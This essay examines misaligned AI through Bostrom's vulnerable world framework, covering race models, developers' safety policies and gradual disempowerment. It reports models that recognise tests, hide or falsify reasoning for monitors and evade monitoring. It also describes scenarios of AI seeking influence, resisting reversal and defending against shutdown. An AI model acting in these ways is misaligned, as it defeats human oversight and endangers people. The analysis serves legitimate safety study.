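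Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the original argument. If the developer refined the argument until it gave a risk of 0.01 per cent, the total would still be about 2 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve the total. So the developer should focus on checking whether the argument is wrong rather than on lowering the risk it estimates.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York is a real example of this. A key part of its safety case put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars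 had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, which supported the physicists' original conclusion that the collider was safe.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, correcting almost any error would raise it. This is their reply to the objection that uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is smaller than the experts think. They accept that the reverse holds for estimates close to one, so anybody nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity should also allow for mistakes in their argument.

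The correction also matters less when the stated risk is already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If a developer's estimate in the example above were 10 per cent, it would already know it had a problem, and allowing for a flawed argument would raise the estimate only to 11 per cent.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the danger if they don't share a weakness. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so show up in cosmic-ray collisions, and that even neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive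 misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and gives four supporting arguments, each of which alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining them. But two of the four draw on experience with earlier models and on an assessment of the current ones, and both could fail if models behaved well because they recognised tests. The report lists underestimated test awareness among its limitations.

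### What if a coordinated planner accepts the risk?

The discussion so far concerns developers who think a system is safe. A planner acting for all of humanity might instead knowingly deploy a dangerous one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this could be reasonable, at least if the planner counts only the interests of people now alive. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and other diseases. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

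His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33 per cent.

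The planner can also wait while research makes the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a fifth of what remains each year, the best time to launch is after a little over three years, when the risk is still almost 10 per cent. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, which is roughly offset by the ordinary deaths during that year.

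Not everyone accepts counting only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom, replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. Including future generations usually favours more caution, since they would lose everything through extinction and little through delay. But it need not rule out all risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

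Whether a catastrophe that followed such a decision would be a Type-0 case depends on how accurately the planner had estimated the risk. If the planner put the risk at 10 per cent and was right, the case should not count as Type-0. Bostrom describes Type-0 disasters as "bad luck, not coordination failure", and this one would be bad luck, but the risk was not hidden, the planner had not misjudged the balance of costs and benefits, and the deployment would have gone well nine times out of ten. If the planner put the risk at 10 per cent and it was really 90, the case would be Type-0, because the planner knew there was some risk but was disastrously wrong about how much.

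The odd case is a planner who correctly put the risk at 90 per cent and launched anyway, as the simple calculation would allow. Devastation would be likely, but Type-0 would not cover it because the danger was not hidden, and there would be no pressure from rivals. The case might resemble Type-2a if the planner imposed the gamble on the many people who would rather wait. Bostrom notes that the young and healthy have less to gain from an early launch than the old and the sick do.

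### Caution, research and delay

If developers sincerely believe a misaligned system is safe, agreement among them does little by itself to prevent its deployment. It removes the pressure to deploy before a rival does, but it doesn't correct errors they all share. If every developer relied on the same faulty test, they could all agree to deploy a dangerous system. A common safety standard might even make this more likely, because nobody would be using a different method that could expose the fault.

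Caution here means asking for more evidence as the possible harm grows, and treating a passed test as one piece of that evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who actively look for bad behaviour. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real, and having outsiders repeat the work independently. In a modest step in this direction, staff from the research organization Transluce are to spend six weeks inside OpenAI checking how well its internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, November 2026).

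Ord and colleagues also suggest comparing a safety argument's predictions with the record of smaller and more common failures. Anthropic did something like this in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. If dangerous systems give some warning through lesser misbehaviour, AI developers are better off in this respect than physicists, who had no minor strangelet disasters to learn from.

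Delay helps if researchers use the time to find defects they would otherwise have missed. Bostrom expects the most useful time to be just after a system is ready but before its full deployment, when researchers can study the system itself instead of weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. He warns that people who pause too early may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. His model of safety testing also makes the rather optimistic assumption that a very dangerous system will usually fail a test. Even then, a system with a 10 per cent risk passes a given test 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a few tests can hardly distinguish them. If systems can recognise the tests, a longer pause will help only if researchers use it to develop methods that don't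 depend on the system's cooperation.

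## Do races for decisive advantage lead to the deployment of unverified AI?

Competition can push developers to deploy AI that nobody has shown to be safe, even if they would all rather wait. In a note to his discussion of "Castle Bravissimo", in which the first nuclear test ignites the atmosphere, Bostrom writes that a race to develop machine superintelligence could be a real-world version of a Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

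### How a race differs from a first strike

In the "safe first strike" scenario, a superpower fires its missiles to destroy its enemy and expects to survive mostly unharmed. A developer in a race wants profits, cures or military power. Devastation is only a possible side effect, and it would hit the developer along with everyone else. The developer therefore has a reason for caution that the superpower lacks.

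That reason is weak compared with the harm at stake. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and a company board of ten people accounts for a tenth of one of those. The rest of the risk is an externality, borne by people who may see little of the profit.

The case is also harder to classify because the harm is uncertain. A race can give powerful actors the incentives that define Type-2a, but the vulnerable world hypothesis also requires devastation to be extremely likely, and a race may not make it so. The classification depends heavily on how much risk competitors would accept.

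### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety, and otherwise succeeds. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability.

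Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the worst possible team taking none.

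Suppose two teams are competing, *μ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both took every precaution, a safety level of 1, each would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. But if one team lowered its safety to 0.82 while the other stayed at 1, its chance of winning would rise to 66 per cent and its chance of winning without a disaster to 54 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so both cut their precautions.

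They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. A small further cut, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

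*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

unless this is more than 1, in which case the teams take every precaution. For the two teams in the example, *s* is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's chance of a safe win has fallen from 50 per cent to 25, so the race has left both worse off by their own standards.

The chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. These are the results for *μ* = 1:

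| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and in these examples adding teams always increases it. Surprisingly, knowledge also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins, but its capability averages only two thirds, so its safety averages one third.

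When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. If the leader is too careful, the second team has reason to take fewer precautions and overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

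The race is less dangerous when skill matters more to winning. If *μ* were 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams that knew neither team's capability would take every precaution. The chance of disaster would still be 33 per cent if each team knew only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities were public. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

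Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that developers publish test results for each new model, so the table's column for total ignorance, which is the most reassuring, is probably the least relevant. The percentages are only illustrations, however, because the model assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and that a team with no precautions would certainly cause a disaster. People who doubt that AI will be badly misaligned by default would reject the second assumption, and with it most of the high figures.

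### Why race for something you cannot control?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against proposals for a US government project to reach superintelligence before China, on the grounds that a state gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it then loses control of it. They grant the proposals' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power, and that states are well informed and act rationally to protect their own survival.

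They then argue that the first assumption makes a loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. It could provide a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because slower progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But fast progress would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it, and a race would draw money and people away from that work. Even if the state kept control, whoever ran the system might have enough power to end democracy at home.

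Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses those last two payoffs, but this version fits their definition.)

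If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is more than one in nine, so with these payoffs a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

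A trust dilemma can end in a race, because if each side expects the other to race, each does best by racing too. Such a race would still fit Type-2a, which already covers a first strike made out of mutual fear. But the remedy changes, because states in a trust dilemma need reassurance more than punishment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same race can be either kind of dilemma, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat by the most hated rival.

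We can apply their formulas to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where small differences in capability strongly affect who wins. If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Racing is therefore irrational, as Katzke and Futerman claim, only if states think a catastrophe would be considerably worse than losing.

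Roussel and colleagues also find a case they call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races. Suppose one state would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does best to pause, because it is still likely to win. The weaker state does best to race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent. The danger in this case comes from the weaker state, whereas Bostrom's note describes a leader under pressure from those behind it.

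### Disagreement and private gain

States and companies disagree about the risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement could remove the threat from China, but the example shows how much the decision depends on a few guesses. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 2 per cent would go ahead even if it thought there was only a 3 per cent chance of China building superintelligence.

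The answer also depends on the government's values. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending humanity. A government that agreed with Compton would hold back in the example above.

Experts disagree too, so they can't settle the matter for governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Dismissing it might make them less likely to start a war over it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control.

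Governments can also misjudge whether their rivals are racing. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by acting as if it already were.

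Private gain is a separate problem. *The Manhattan Trap* models states that want to survive, but most frontier developers are companies, whose leaders and investors can make fortunes before anyone knows whether superintelligence is controllable. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2 in the payoffs above, a developer would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the developer would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

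AI companies already face this pressure. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. An AI researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The researcher also said that more senior employees were more concerned, so ignorance of the risk does not fully explain why companies keep building.

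### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers say that their safeguards depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

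The clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's restrictions achieve less, and relaxing them may add little to the overall risk. But a second misaligned system would still be dangerous after a rival had deployed one, because each could cause a catastrophe separately.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set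 the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

This is very close to the choice in Bostrom's note, and the argument may be sincere. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a more careful developer could prevent that launch by first launching its own system, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would halve the risk. But if the rival launched anyway, and the two risks were independent, the total risk would be 28 per cent. The argument also requires the developer to be more careful than its rivals, and developers who all believe this about themselves can't all be right.

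Rivals sometimes step in when a company refuses. Axios reports in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The case shows that a customer may lose little when one developer refuses, although the dispute was not about misalignment.

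### Models that companies hold back

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a growing fear of the companies' unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release the strongest ones safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

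These accounts are anonymous and describe what employees fear their employers will do. Neither company has released the models in question, so the report is as much evidence of restraint as of recklessness. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

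Developers have sometimes held back models they considered dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). It was the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 to have its general release delayed for fear of harm to society, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. This contradicts a simple race model in which the leader always launches. But the main worry was misuse, which a company can reduce by choosing its customers. That does much less to reduce the risk from a model with dangerous goals of its own.

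OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is a harder case. The company slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It then paused some other work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". As Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It is encouraging that one leading company slowed down without waiting for the other.

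However, the delay was short. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after news of the slowdown, and initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The model was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), and Altman said that week that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Although OpenAI took precautions, it released a system that it was less able to check than the previous one.

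The companies have also asked for outside help in slowing down, as one would expect from developers in a trust dilemma. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores was unimpressed, citing in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) technology companies' long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

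A company can deploy a model internally without releasing it to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but that its staff used it "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, so the decision not to release it is weak evidence of caution. A company in a race has less reason to forgo internal use than to forgo a public launch, because a model that speeds up research helps the company compete even if customers never use it.

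## Does misaligned AI resemble climate change?

Developers race partly because office workers want help with their reports, companies want lower wage bills, and investors want a share of the profits. If the danger came from all these people together, misaligned AI would be a Type-2b vulnerability, like climate change, and restraining a few developers might not be enough. This description fits some AI catastrophes reasonably well, mainly those in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back, but it fits poorly when one system could cause the catastrophe by itself.

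### What makes "worse global warming" different

In "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines a world where ordinary emissions are devastating because a few facts about nature are different. The climate might be several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, or fossil fuels might be more plentiful and clean energy harder to develop. In one version, the gases build up for years with little noticeable harm, and then temperatures rise sharply. Bostrom adds that geoengineering may also have to be impossible, since otherwise people could cool the planet.

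No single driver or power station in this scenario can ruin civilization, so the incentive to pollute has to appeal to ordinary people, as money, status and convenience do. Dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so a state could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment, without watching everyone in advance. States would still have to agree on the rules.

### A saving of less than 1 per cent

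Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show how small the temptation could be. Suppose almost anybody could save a fraction *X* of their annual income by taking a private action that would devastate civilization if half the world's population took it. If *X* were zero, few people would bother. Bostrom guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity, which would be consistent with how little most people give to global charities. He acknowledges that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they would give to prevent it.

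Some invented numbers show why the temptation is hard to resist. Suppose between 3 and 5 billion people will take the action, with every total in that range equally likely, and devastation begins at 4 billion. The chance that one person's choice triggers the devastation is then one in 2 billion. If devastation kills 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, the chance that the choice kills the person who makes it is about one in 13 billion, so a selfish person would take the action to save a few pence. But each additional person who takes the action causes, without noticing, an average of 0.6 deaths (1.2 billion divided by 2 billion).

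Making people more altruistic would be of limited help. If it took a private benefit (*X*) of 2 per cent to tempt half of them, instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only from technologies whose benefit lay between those two figures. The benefit from AI could easily be larger. For example, a system that did half an hour of someone's eight-hour working day would save them about 6 per cent of their working time.

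AI also differs from carbon dioxide in that the temptation to use it grows as more companies give in. A driver saves about as much time whether or not the neighbours drive, but a company has more reason to use AI once its competitors do, because it may otherwise lose customers to them, so *X* rises. However, the harm from AI is much harder to identify. A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect whoever emits it, but it isn't obvious what damage a dentist does by letting an AI system book appointments. Anyone who thinks AI is a Type-2b vulnerability has to explain what that damage is.

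### Getting what you measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave one explanation in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't. For example, it is easier to learn to persuade somebody than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for improving whatever people measure.

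Companies, police forces and legislators would all have reasons to adopt such systems, and the results might be good at first. Later, the measures would no longer match what people wanted. A police force trying to reduce complaints might suppress them, and advisers might convince investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. People would correct each fault as they noticed it, until the arrangement became too complicated for them to understand and the corrections required AI. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

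In the second part of the essay, some AI systems seek influence, behave well while that helps them gain it, and then fail together during a crisis such as a war. This is much closer to the usual picture of misaligned AI, though it still requires people to have already delegated a great deal to AI.

Commenting on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that the slow catastrophe is unstable. People who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the slow period might be short, perhaps only a year or so between things going wrong and robots taking over. He focused on it because it was the last time anybody could have prevented the disaster. His median expectation was that people would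 solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he did not claim that devastation was "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires.

### The production web

A government could in principle give Christiano's police force a better target. By contrast, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a catastrophe in which correcting any one organization would hardly matter. In its main story, companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that don't automate fall behind. Automated mines, builders and factories begin trading mostly with one another, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their goods are so cheap that courts, which judge the companies by consumer welfare, find it hard to see any harm. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives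 are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, to shut down. The machines gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of being bypassed, and both versions end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome does not depend much on who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person stops on the way, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's plans may be easier than changing one member's. Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down a particular AI company would not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

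This is very close to Bostrom's definition of Type-2b, but it isn't clear why competition should force companies to starve their own shareholders. A company whose AI faithfully served its owners could automate just as fully and spend some of the profits on people. It would grow more slowly than a rival that reinvested everything. Suppose the two companies start out equal, and the first grows by 27 per cent a year while its rival grows by 30. After 30 years the rival is twice as large. The first company has lost a serious amount of influence, but its owners can still easily afford food as long as the law protects their property. Critch's ending therefore requires competition and either widespread misalignment or a failure of the law.

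### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why the law and other institutions might stop protecting people. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they have so far needed people to run them. If AI ends this dependence, votes and purchases may also lose much of their force, even if no AI system plots to seize power.

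Companies pay wages because they need workers, and the workers' spending gives other companies a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, less income reaches ordinary people, and their wishes have less effect on what companies produce. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so even a dictator has to keep many of them reasonably content. A state that taxed automated companies and used AI officials and police could ignore its citizens. Culture has depended on people to create and pass on every song, news story and ideology. AI could produce most of these, and the ones that spread best might exploit human weaknesses. The changes reinforce one another, since rich automated companies could pay for persuasion and lobbying that led to further automation.

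Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, because he had tried for some time to make a similar case with little success. Jedlička (2026) is much more critical in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that every feedback loop in the paper makes the problem worse, and that the paper overlooks organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organize. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

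These objections give good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but less reason to doubt that they would eventually lose it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Strikes work only because employers need the strikers, and AI might remove that need. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while employers still needed human labour. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could avoid falling behind, which Christiano and Critch both doubt.

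Bostrom raises a more hopeful possibility in a note about rulers with AI police and robot workers. They could kill much of their population without provoking a revolt or an economic crash, but he thinks they would often have less reason to, because the police would keep them in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. People in such a state would be powerless but comfortable, which might not count as devastation in Bostrom's sense. Kulveit and colleagues also describe the risk of disempowerment as "substantial", which is much weaker than "extremely likely".

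### How much have people delegated?

The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) reports that organizations are rapidly deploying AI agents. A July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, notes that ChatGPT alone has nearly a billion users. But the number of users is a poor measure of delegation, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter may still decide whether to send it.

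It would be more useful to know how much of AI's work people check. At Anthropic, staff read only about one in 2,000 of the records that automated monitors flag. But an AI company is not a typical employer, and gradual disempowerment depends more on what happens in banks, courts and ministries. An official there who signs every decision but always accepts the system's recommendation may be deciding very little.

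Misaligned AI also differs from climate change in that AI systems could resist people's attempts to reverse course. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that opposed going back.

### Many customers, few developers

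The comparison with climate change is weakest when one system could cause a catastrophe alone. Halving future emissions would roughly halve further warming, so even a partial agreement is worth having. If a single deployment could devastate civilization, persuading half the world's companies not to deploy the system might achieve very little, and punishing the few who did would come too late. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction, describing gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents rather than a single defining event caused by one agent.

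The cases that most resemble climate change have the least to do with misalignment. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because the harm would come from the combined effect of all those requests. In that case, it would be a Type-2b vulnerability, but it would not involve misaligned AI in the sense used here.

In a mixed case, customers and investors supply the incentive and a few developers make the decisive choice. Suppose 50 million people each pay a developer $20 a month, or $12 billion a year in total. No subscriber has deployed anything dangerous, and one cancellation makes no difference. But together the subscribers fund the next model, and they may leave for a rival if the developer holds it back.

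A better environmental comparison for this case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in fridges and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer and also warm the planet, and Bostrom suggests a variant of his "worse global warming" scenario in which industry had needed far more of them. Huge numbers of people bought the products, but relatively few companies made the gases, so governments could phase them out through the Montreal Protocol without policing every household. Bostrom counts that treaty as a success, but he is not confident in the world's efforts on climate change.

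As long as a few developers control the dangerous systems, Type-2a is the better description, and widespread demand helps explain why their incentives are so strong. A developer gives up that control if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), as Meta and DeepSeek have done with some models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't recall it, even if it later becomes more cautious. If the danger comes from how millions of people use the model, the vulnerability is Type-2b again.

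A problem with many causes can also end in one decisive act. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and raises the concern that AI may be more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". Its author guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict the best new models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Millions of people would have contributed to the crisis, but a government would start the war, so an agreement between the two governments might still prevent it, even if it did nothing about the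 lost jobs.

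## Is misaligned AI one dangerous invention or a series of separate risks?

Misaligned AI is closer to a series of risks than to a single black ball, because several developers keep building and deploying new systems. Even if each deployment carries only a small risk of devastation, enough of them could make devastation "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. But risk accumulates this way only if the deployments' risks are largely separate. If all the systems are safe or dangerous for the same reason, repeated deployment adds much less risk.

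### What counts as a draw?

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, drawing a ball represents making a discovery, and what people then do with the discovery is a consequence of that draw. "Easy nukes" is one ball, even though hundreds of people use it to destroy hundreds of cities. By that standard, the ball for AI would be a method of training systems that gives them enormous abilities and, by default, goals their developers did not intend. This fits the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which is about levels of technology, because a civilization either has the method or doesn't.

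A training method endangers nobody until somebody uses it to train a system, whose goals nobody has yet examined. The danger grows when the developer's staff start using the system, and again when the public does. Releasing the system gives it more users and more opportunities to cause harm but doesn't change its goals, so a million copies of one model are not a million independent chances of misalignment.

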